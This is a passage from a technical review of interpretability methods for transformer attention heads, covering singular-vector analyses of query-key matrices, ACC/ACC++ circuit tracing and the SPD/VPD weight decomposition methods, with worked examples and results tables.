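Suppose a head has two directions, with singular values of 4 and 1, and the query vector has projections of 0.5 on $u_1$ and 3 on $u_2$. The head can attend to three positions:

| Position | Projections on $v_1$ and $v_2$ | First term | Second term | Score |
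|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 and 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| B | 2 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 and −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The second term supplies 92 percent of the score at A, although it has the smaller singular value. At B, the first term supplies the whole score. A head can therefore use all its directions over the course of a text but only a few for each score. Compressing the matrix in the usual way, by keeping only the directions with the largest singular values, would lose most of the score at A.

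### A few directions per score in GPT-2

Much of the evidence comes from the indirect-object task, in which a model must identify who receives something. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and signals from earlier heads make them less likely to copy the name that occurs twice. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick replaced the output of one of these earlier heads with a multiple of a single singular vector. By varying the multiple, they could control which name the copying head avoided. The signal concerned the name's relative position, not its identity.

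They had selected one or two singular vectors by hand in each case. Franco and Crovella (2024) automated the choice in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. For each score, they discarded the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. On 256 prompts of this kind, this usually left 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. The number was similarly small on excerpts of ordinary text.

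The number of terms depended on the head's function. A previous-token head mainly used one direction, and a head that steers copying away from the repeated name used about six. A duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token, used many. This makes sense because checking that two tokens are identical means comparing them along many dimensions.

These counts make scores look somewhat sparser than they are, because the rule counts how many terms are enough to reach the score, which can be fewer than the number that affect it. If the terms are 6, 5 and −5, the rule keeps only the 6 because the other two cancel, but deleting the 5 would lower the score from 6 to 1. Franco and Crovella also analysed only cases in which a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first, so the result gives little evidence about heads that spread their attention.

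Their interventions are better evidence that the directions matter. Almost every earlier head writes something that a later head can read, so counting each head's whole contribution to a score makes far too many heads look important. Projecting the contributions onto the few selected directions left a small group, including heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. Deleting what one of these heads wrote along the selected directions nearly always made the model worse at the task, and doubling it made the model better. Yet these edits typically changed the length of the residual-stream vector by less than 1 percent. The traced circuit only partly matched the published one. Even after the researchers kept only its most frequent connections, about half of its heads were in the published circuit, and it included 69 percent of the published heads.

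### Relative attention

A large score does not guarantee attention, because softmax compares it with the scores at other positions. In their next paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for the signals that make a head attend to one token rather than others. A signal here is something earlier parts of the network write along directions the head reads. They call their method attention-causal communication (ACC).

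ACC replaces softmax with a linear measure, which their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines as the score of a position minus the average score of the others. With $n$ positions to choose from, the relative attention is

$$r(q,k) = s(q,k) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq k} s(q,j)$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits over the singular directions just as a score does. In the example above, the relative attention on A is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5. The first direction contributes 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 and the second contributes 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. The first direction raises the score at A slightly, but it favours the other positions.

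If a position receives more than $1/n$ of the attention, its relative attention is positive. Its exponentiated score then exceeds the average exponentiated score, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so the score itself is above average. Removing signals until the relative attention reaches zero therefore always brings the attention weight down to $1/n$ or less.

The reverse does not hold. With scores of 3, 4 and −10, the first position has a relative attention of 6 but an attention weight of only 0.27, less than a third. The third score has almost no effect on the softmax but pulls the average down. Here, ACC would keep removing signals after the head had stopped favouring the position, and so would count signals that made no difference.

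To trace a circuit, ACC first finds the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the relative attention. It then finds the smallest set of earlier contributions along those directions that also add up to it. This takes a single run of the model and no altered prompts. Franco and Crovella also found "control signals" that make heads attend to the first token when they have no useful information to move. Some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical in several heads, so the heads seem to share a mechanism for switching off.

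### ACC++ and the return of softmax

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, returned to analyzing the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, writes the residual stream as the sum of contributions from the token embedding, earlier heads and MLPs. It projects each contribution onto each singular direction and treats each pair of component and direction as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them starting with the largest effect, recomputing softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It does this separately for the query side and the key side.

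The ranking uses Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between a baseline and the real input instead of measuring it only at the real input. This avoids the problem of saturated softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and 0, the gradient at 3 predicted a drop in the weight of 0.14. The average gradient between 0 and 3 predicts 0.453, the true drop.

The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of ACC. These are the average numbers of connections per prompt on the indirect-object task, along with the share of signals that Franco and colleagues counted as interpretable:

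| Model | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Part of the reduction occurs because ACC++ stops once the attention weight is below the threshold, while ACC continues until relative attention is gone. But the attention weight is the better measure for explaining why a head attended somewhere.

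The share of signals counted as interpretable depends on a lenient test. A language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model then used the description to try to tell those texts from random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its texts significantly more often than random ones. In Gemma-2, the median precision was 0.58, so typically about four in ten of the texts the judge accepted were random. The interpretable share also fell from the smallest models to the largest, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

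Some of the descriptions help explain behaviour. GPT-2 uses different signals depending on the order of the names. When the name to be copied comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, which makes the copying head attend to "Kelly". When the name comes first, the model relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Pythia's circuits vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names. Averaging over prompts, as many circuit-finding methods do, would blend these mechanisms.

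The connections in an ACC++ graph show which signals made a head attend to a position, but not which features supplied the content that the head then moved. An attribution graph with frozen attention has almost the opposite limitation. In the earlier example with a marker feature and a content feature, only the marker feature would get a connection in ACC++. ACC++ also traces backwards only through heads, so it does not explain how an MLP computed a signal. Because it never reruns the model with a signal removed, its graph would not show a later head compensating for the loss. Franco and colleagues did remove subsets of signals in separate tests on the indirect-object task, and this often changed the model's performance measurably.

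Researchers can also choose singular directions by optimising for a task, as Ahmad, Joshi and Modi did in *Beyond Components* (2025). According to *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, they found that one head can carry out several independent computations, and that intervening along individual singular directions switches these on or off. This offers a way to separate the computations within a head, provided that each has its own directions.

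### Why singular vectors might match features

The definition of a singular vector does not involve features, so it is surprising that the two should coincide. The paper on alignment offers an explanation based on a toy model, theorems and a prediction about real models.

The toy model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions and learns to recover which features are present from their sum. When trained only on this task, it arranges the features in 10 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added an attention head that should attend whenever one particular feature is present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along these two features. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which reduces interference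 when the model recovers its inputs.

The same happened with 20 feature pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, when each pair had a different target strength. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pairs aligned one after another, from strongest to weakest. Alignment therefore occurs partly because the features shift to fit the head. In a real model, a feature has to work for many heads and MLPs at once, so it may be less free to shift.

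A theorem describes the simplest case. Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the query and key features the head should respond to, and let $\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top$ summarise how all the features on each side are arranged. The trained query-key matrix is then proportional to

$$(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1)^\top$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both $\Sigma$ matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors point exactly along $x_1$ and $y_1$. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from directions that many other features share. The formal version of the theorem uses this matrix to define the target scores, then shows that training recovers it. The matrix is the best least-squares fit to the rule "attend when both features are present", but the proof does not show that softmax training on that rule would produce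 the same matrix.

Features in language models are far from evenly spread. A further theorem guarantees approximate alignment if the deviation from an even spread is small. When the deviation is equal on both sides, the guarantee is informative only below about 0.11 on the paper's scale. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in and measured deviations between 10 and 55 in GPT-2. They therefore tested the toy model with deviations of up to 50, and the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, but a cosine of 0.75 still corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. The test also stretched the features along only one direction, whereas real features may be uneven in many.

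Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If a head responds to a few features and each has its own singular direction, a few terms should dominate the relative attention. They measured this with

$$S = \frac{\big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_i |t_i|\big)^2}{\frac{1}{r}\sum_i t_i^2}$$

where $t_i$ is the contribution of direction $i$. $S$ is 1 if all contributions are equally large and $1/r$ if only one is nonzero. Unlike the earlier counts, it does not let positive and negative terms cancel.

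In Pythia-160M, the researchers tracked $S$ during training for the heads known to take part in the indirect-object task. The average over these heads fell, much as $S$ had in the toy model. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full relative attention, though some heads remained much less sparse. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, $S$ no longer fell. The sparsity therefore depends on the particular directions, and a few dominant singular values cannot explain it.

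This is good evidence that training aligns a head's singular directions with something in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that it aligns them with meaningful features. The paper acknowledges that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that are overrepresented among all features. If every query vector had a large component along one such direction, that direction's term could dominate regardless of what the text was about.

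### Finding the subspace for a chosen property

Lee and colleagues start from a property a head might use and look for the part of the query-key space that carries it. Their method needs examples in which the property matches and examples in which it doesn't, but it requires no dictionary or training.

Let $Q$ be the query vector $W_Q x_q$, and let $K^+$ and $K^-$ be key vectors that match and fail to match it on the chosen property, while other properties stay the same. The contrastive covariance is the difference between two averages over many examples:

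$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[Q\,(K^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q\,(K^-)^\top\big]$$

For example, suppose the first coordinate of each query and key is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, with both categories equally common, and the second coordinate is always 5. The product of the first coordinates is 1 when the categories match and −1 when they don't, so the difference is 2. The product of the second coordinates is 25 in both cases, so it cancels. $\Delta C$ therefore contains only the category direction, even though the second coordinate contributes far more to the score.

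A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives paired directions for queries and keys. The estimated rank of the property is the number of pairs needed to capture 99 percent of the squared size of $\Delta C$. In trained toy heads with two known properties, this method recovered the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few dimensions, it stored the properties in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

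In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, corresponded to a single direction (a rank of 1). To test the five directions together, they swapped the parts of two items' key vectors that lay in this five-dimensional subspace, using items from different categories. Much of the attention moved from the item in the requested category to the other item, far more than when they swapped a random subspace of the same size. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use information outside this subspace.

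They also gave the model lists of which object was in which box, then asked about one object. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. The subspace for place had rank 2 or 3, and the subspace for identity had rank 9 or 10, apparently regardless of how many objects were in the lists. Swapping two boxes' components in either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

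These ranks help explain why methods with one-dimensional matches work for some kinds of selection and not for others. Choosing a category takes one pair of directions, but matching an object's identity takes about ten. This is consistent with the broad set of directions in GPT-2's duplicate-token head and with Lorsa's loss of accuracy when its QK circuits had too few dimensions.

The same subspaces can split each score into two explained parts and a leftover, by projecting the query onto the subspace for place and then projecting the remainder onto the subspace for identity. If the subspaces overlap, the split depends on which projection comes first. The larger limitation is that researchers have to think of a property before they can test for it. The method can confirm that a head uses categories, but it cannot list what else the head uses, and the property researchers choose may not match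 the units the model works in.

### When singular vectors and features come apart

The singular value decomposition requires no such choice, but its directions must be orthogonal. Suppose a query-key matrix is the sum of two equally strong rank-one pieces, one for each of two feature pairs. The two key features are orthogonal, but the two query features have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The largest singular value then corresponds to a query direction halfway between the two query features and a key direction halfway between the two key features. When only one pair is present, its score of 1 splits into singular terms of 0.8 and 0.2, and the split is the same for either pair.

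The same term supplies most of the score in both cases. Someone who saw only this sparsity would conclude that the head responds to one feature pair, when it responds to two. Sparse scores therefore do not prove alignment, even though alignment predicts them.

Alignment should also fail when several feature pairs are equally strong, because their singular values are then equal and any rotation of the singular vectors is an equally valid decomposition. A head that compares token identities along many dimensions is probably close to this case. The target strengths differed in the toy models where every pair aligned, which makes the directions easier to tell apart.

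A query feature may also interact equally with several key features. If there are three and they are orthogonal, the head has a single key singular vector, which points along their sum and has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. The answer-selecting head in Claude 3.5 Haiku may work like this, since its key weights map many kinds of relevant content close together. The singular vector would still describe what the head reads, but it would not match any feature in a dictionary.

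A head also has no more singular directions than dimensions. In a toy head given more feature pairs than it had dimensions, the strongest pairs kept their own directions, while the weakest shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could then confuse a feature from one of these weak pairs with a feature from another. This may be common in language models, because a single head responds to many different contexts.

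Rotary position embeddings complicate this decomposition. ACC++ applies the rotations to the token vectors, so it can keep one matrix per head instead of decomposing a separate one for every distance between tokens. The total score still depends only on that distance, but how it divides among the singular directions depends on the tokens' absolute positions. Moving both tokens one place along can therefore shift credit from one singular direction to another without changing the score. In a toy model with rotary embeddings, features still aligned with the singular vectors of the unrotated matrix, including a pair whose effect depended on distance.

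Finally, each decomposition covers one head and uses only its query and key weights. If two heads share a behaviour, each gets its own set of directions, and a researcher has to notice the resemblance afterwards. The decomposition also does not account for what happens after the attention score is computed. A term may be large at a position that gets little weight after the softmax, or may direct attention to content that no later layer uses. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use a method that can learn more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and select the pieces by their effect on the model's final output.

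## Learning weight components under a sparsity penalty

Unlike the singular value decomposition, parameter decomposition learns its rank-one components by training and does not require them to be orthogonal. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a version called SPD and tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they largely knew in advance. An earlier method made every component as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. In SPD, each component belongs to a single matrix.

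In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a whole language model and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition. They abbreviate it to VPD because APD already stood for an earlier method.

### More pieces than the rank

For each weight matrix $W^l$, VPD learns $C$ subcomponents and keeps track of a remainder:

$$W^l = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta^l$$

The remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact.

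One of the toy networks shows why it helps to have more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. It compresses five input values, few of which are nonzero at the same time, into two numbers and then reconstructs the five. Its first matrix has two rows and five columns, so two rank-one pieces would be enough to represent it, but nearly every input would then need both. SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used five, one for each column, so an input that uses only one column needs only one subcomponent. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

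Some mechanisms consist of several subcomponents. In another toy network, 50 neurons compute 100 different functions. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and the matrix that reads from the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were all used together. The individual directions of these 50 have no meaning, because any other 50 with the same sum would work equally well. A researcher has to group them and treat the sum as one mechanism. VPD includes a clustering step for this, but Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used it because they could usually interpret single subcomponents in their language model.

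### Causal importance and masks

A second network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. A value of 0 means we can remove the subcomponent at that position, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means we have to keep it.

In SPD, each subcomponent had its own tiny predictor, which received only the input's projection onto $v_c$. VPD uses one large transformer that takes the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at all positions, including later ones. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model that VPD decomposes.

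A predictor of this size could do much of the model's work itself, by switching on exactly those pieces that happen to produce the right output. To prevent this, training does not use the importances as switches. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

which can lie anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0.3 can lose up to 70 percent of its strength. The remainder has importance 0 by definition, so its mask can take any value. Writing $W'(r)$ for the masked matrices and $f$ for the model's output on input $x$, the ideal is

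$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every choice of } r$$

This is stricter than requiring the model to work with all the unimportant subcomponents removed. Suppose two subcomponents of a head's key matrix add +4 and −4 to the same attention score, and everything else adds 2. The only other position the head can attend to has a score of 0.

| Subcomponents left in place | Score | Attention weight |
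|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only the one that adds 4 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Only the one that subtracts 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the score is $2 + 4(m_A - m_B)$. If both subcomponents had an importance of 0, the score could be anything from −2 to 6. If only the first were marked as important, removing the second would still raise the score to 6. Even if both had an importance of 0.9, the score could move by 0.4 in either direction. So if the model's output depends on this attention weight, both subcomponents need an importance close to 1, even though the model would work just as well without the pair.

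Two subcomponents can be interchangeable, like the two positions in the earlier example of attention self-repair, which held the same content and were each enough alone. One subcomponent can then have an importance of 1 and the other 0, because any mask on the second preserves the output as long as the first stays. The condition does not determine which one gets the 1. An importance of 0 therefore does not show that a subcomponent has no effect in the original model, where both are present.

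### Five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the predictor together on the weighted sum of five losses. The simplest one keeps the remainder small, so that the subcomponents add up to the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_l \|\Delta^l\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues call this property parameter faithfulness.

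If every importance were 1, no mask could change anything, and the condition on the masks would hold trivially. The importance minimality loss therefore penalises high values, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_c g_{t,c}^{\,p}$$

The sums run over all $T$ token positions in a batch and all subcomponents of all matrices. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.1 therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, and the loss approaches a count of the subcomponents in use.

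Two reconstruction losses enforce mechanistic faithfulness, which here means that the output survives the removal of unimportant subcomponents in any combination. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D$, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first averages over random masks, and the second uses the worst masks that an optimiser can find:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\, D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\, D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big)$$

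In practice, each training step draws only one random set of masks and applies it to a random selection of the matrices.

The last loss is new in VPD and is meant to keep subcomponents simple. A rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs, and the importance loss provides no reason to separate them. Suppose a subcomponent is important at eight positions in a batch, four for each job. If we split it in two, each half is important at four positions, and the total is still eight. The frequency minimality loss breaks this tie:

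$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,c}^{\,p}$$

Without the factor $1/T$, the penalty for the single subcomponent is $8 \log_2 9$, or about 25.4. The penalty for the two halves together is $2 \times 4 \log_2 5$, or about 18.6, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best. They still saw signs of subcomponents with two unrelated functions, one when the input pointed along $v_c$ and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

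### Random and adversarial masks

SPD used only random masks. These would quickly expose the pair with +4 and −4, because two independent masks are rarely equal, but they can miss errors spread over many subcomponents. Suppose 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically move the score by about 0.3, while an adversary that keeps all the positive subcomponents and removes all the negative ones raises it by 5.

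VPD finds such masks by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the values $r_c$ in the direction that increases the error and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. Starting over on every batch would be slow, so the adversary keeps its values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. It uses a separate value for each slot in the batch and each token position, but the texts in those slots change at every step, so it cannot tune the values closely to one text.

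When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, an adversary could afterwards find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. In a run otherwise identical to the main one, leaving out this loss hurt most when the values $r_c$ were small, which is when the masks remove most of the unimportant subcomponents.

The random loss also remains in the total, where it keeps training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of typical ones. Bushnaq and colleagues left out any loss that uses the importances as masks, because they found that almost perfect reconstruction was trivial to get that way and gave little evidence of whether the pieces reflect the model's own computation.

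### Why splitting does not pay

Dictionaries of activations tend to suffer from feature splitting. As a dictionary grows, it replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, each active in fewer contexts, because this improves sparsity or accuracy. In the extreme, it could have one feature for every training example.

A weight decomposition could in principle look misleadingly sparse in the same way. Suppose part of a network copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Its matrix is the identity, which can be described by two subcomponents, one for each axis. Most inputs need both. But we could instead use four subcomponents of the form $d\,d^\top$, where the directions $d$ are 45 degrees apart, and count only the one best aligned with the input as important. For the input (1, 0), the subcomponent along (1, 0) gives exactly the right output, so it seems that an input needs only one subcomponent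 instead of two.

The masks reveal this because the subcomponent at 45 degrees supposedly has no importance for the input (1, 0), so a mask may leave it on. It then adds (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. With more directions, the model could match more inputs with a single subcomponent, but more of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents could then spoil the output. A lookup table with one component for each training text fails for the same reason, because the components for all the other texts would have to leave the output unchanged whenever they were on.

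In SPD, splitting a subcomponent into two identical halves doubles its penalty, because the network still needs both halves and each has an importance of about 1. In a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, by contrast, replacing a feature of activation 1 with two of activation 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this by inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the network with five inputs. SPD had 20 subcomponents available but used only two for the identity. In a larger version with 40 inputs and a hidden layer of ten dimensions, it used ten subcomponents. However, when they set the importance penalty too high in the network with 100 functions, SPD split one matrix into too many pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this excess splitting to a flaw in the training procedure that allowed masks to become negative.

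They repeated the test on their language model, giving VPD 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many subcomponents as in the main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed roughly constant. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all of their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split pieces merely because it has room for more.

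A second comparison, which matches components between runs by the direction they write, is weaker evidence. In a small transcoder dictionary, 57 percent of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of VPD's subcomponents. But few of VPD's subcomponents could have had several matches, because they match poorly between runs in general. Between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best match for a rank-one subcomponent had an average cosine similarity of just 0.28.

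Some disagreement is expected, since a mechanism that needs several pieces can be divided in many ways, as with the 50 subcomponents in the toy network. But grouping the pieces into larger components raised the similarity to only 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. If so, a researcher can say that a given set of pieces accounts for the model's behaviour, but not that it is the only set that does.

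### One recipe for every matrix

The five losses involve only a matrix, the pieces it splits into, and the model's final output, with no term specific to attention or MLPs.

In VPD, a piece of a query matrix is unimportant if the residual stream has nothing along the direction it reads. It is also unimportant if no key overlaps with the direction it writes, or if softmax is so saturated that the change in score has no effect. A piece of an MLP matrix may be unimportant because the neurons it feeds stay inactive. Training doesn't need to distinguish these cases, because removing the piece leaves the output unchanged in all of them.

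VPD decomposes the matrices on either side of softmax, but not softmax itself. It also applies masks separately at each position, while its loss compares the outputs at all positions. A piece of a key matrix is therefore important at a position if any later output depends on it there, and we cannot tell from its importance which query used it.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), published between SPD and VPD, was an early application of SPD to attention. It decomposed an attention-only model with two layers of one head each, trained on an induction task, and according to Bushnaq and colleagues it identified the induction heads. It also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and described a danger of such narrow data. If a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can write new computation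 into the unused components and may produce a neat circuit that the original model doesn't contain.

### A whole language model

The decomposition of the four-layer language model covers about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, because it leaves out the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. (The count of 6,500 to 7,000 in the splitting test used a different threshold.) On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at any one position. The second layer had 848 live subcomponents, with an average of 19 above zero per position, while the last layer had 3,472, with an average of 92.

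Ten thousand live subcomponents is only about 415 per matrix, but each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. If the matrices have full rank, as trained matrices normally do, the live subcomponents cannot add up to them exactly. Part of each matrix must then be in the dead subcomponents or the remainder, which the model supposedly doesn't need.

How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on the masks. One measure of this is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Another is the share of pretraining compute recovered. At 10 percent, the masked model does only as well as the original did after 10 percent of its training.

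| Masks | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All the rows except the first leave out the remainder. The row for importance above 0 corresponds to the figure of 205 subcomponents per position. With only these subcomponents, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls from 6.7 to 5.3 percent, the level the model had reached after about an eighth of its training.

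Compute recovered is a harsh measure because late in training a model needs a lot of compute for a small improvement. Leaving out the remainder raises the cross-entropy by only 0.01, but this corresponds to losing 18 percent of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their figures of 8 to 27 percent for a whole model favourable compared with the 10 percent recovered when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced one layer of GPT-4. They concede that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

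Random masks work better than keeping only the important subcomponents because they leave the others partly on. The subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant must therefore contribute something to the model's predictions, at least together. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 changes little, so subcomponents with very small importance values add almost nothing.

### Masks chosen to do damage

To test mechanistic faithfulness, Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary search for harmful masks on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each. As in training, the adversary could weaken or remove weight components only within the limits set by their importances.

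| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks gave a divergence of about 0.24 in a similar evaluation. A model that assigned the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of about 8. After 160 steps, the adversary had made the model far worse than this uniform model without fully removing any subcomponent that counted as fully important.

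Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong target. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given input each add a little noise. Normally this noise largely cancels. An unrestricted adversary can change the output by removing every circuit whose noise is negative and keeping every one whose noise is positive, as with the hundred small contributions to a score in the example above. All these circuits would then have to count as important, even though the network hardly uses them on that input. A short description that leaves them out would be mostly faithful and much more useful.

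They propose instead to judge robustness by practical needs, so that a decomposition only has to withstand the removals people would realistically make. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and check that other texts are unaffected. This choice is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text.

This is a reasonable argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't explain the numbers in the table well. The evaluation already makes the adversary use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts, so that it can't exploit noise on individual texts. By the paper's reasoning, masks that do damage across so many texts should point to systematic flaws in the decomposition. But with tens of thousands of values to adjust, the adversary may still have fitted the noise in that particular batch. Applying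 its masks to a new batch would help to tell the two explanations apart.

The practical standard also lacks a threshold. One purpose of robustness is to let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, a model with both sets should give the right output on both texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, or how robust it would need to be, but they suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

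Switching on the subcomponents that are important for *other* texts would be a more realistic test than using random or fully adversarial masks, because this is what happens when explanations are combined. The paper suggests that a future adversary could concentrate on masks of this kind.

### Trouble in deeper models

VPD's results come from a small model, and an outside test on larger ones went badly. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD on one matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

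| Model and matrix | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP output | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3 8B, attention output | 22% | 57% |

Editing the weights gave similar results. Cao and colleagues removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. In all three models, VPD's subcomponents did no better than an equal number picked at random, while those from their own method did 2.7 to 6.7 times better than random.

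They blame the distance between the matrix and the loss. VPD's training signal for a matrix comes only from the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers. Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It also ties each piece to a sparse feature of the residual stream, so the piece is on only when the feature is active. Yet adding a similar local loss to VPD raised its scores on the odd-one-out test only to 43, 25 and 24 percent, and its edits were still no better than random. The distance from the loss can therefore be only part of the problem.

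Poor tuning may also contribute. Cao and colleagues gave the importance loss the same weight in all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this setting is among the most sensitive and often needs adjusting for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues also advise that deeper models may need more adversarial steps, but Cao and colleagues kept to three. However, a version of VPD that adjusted the sparsity penalty automatically did not change Cao and colleagues' conclusions.

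These results count against VPD in its current form more than against decomposing weights, since the rival method also decomposes weights. But the rival method omits the losses that require the output to be preserved under arbitrary removals, so it lacks the safeguard against splitting. The comparison also included no query or key matrix, so it did not test how either method handles selection in a large model.

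## What weight components show about selection and movement in attention

Researchers have examined query and key subcomponents in a toy model, whose algorithm they knew in advance, and in the four-layer language model. In both, a few subcomponents were enough to describe where the heads attend, while moving information took many more. Most of the selection in these two models is simple, however, so the results may not reverse the pattern found in work on activations, where movement is easier to explain than selection.

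### Induction in a toy model

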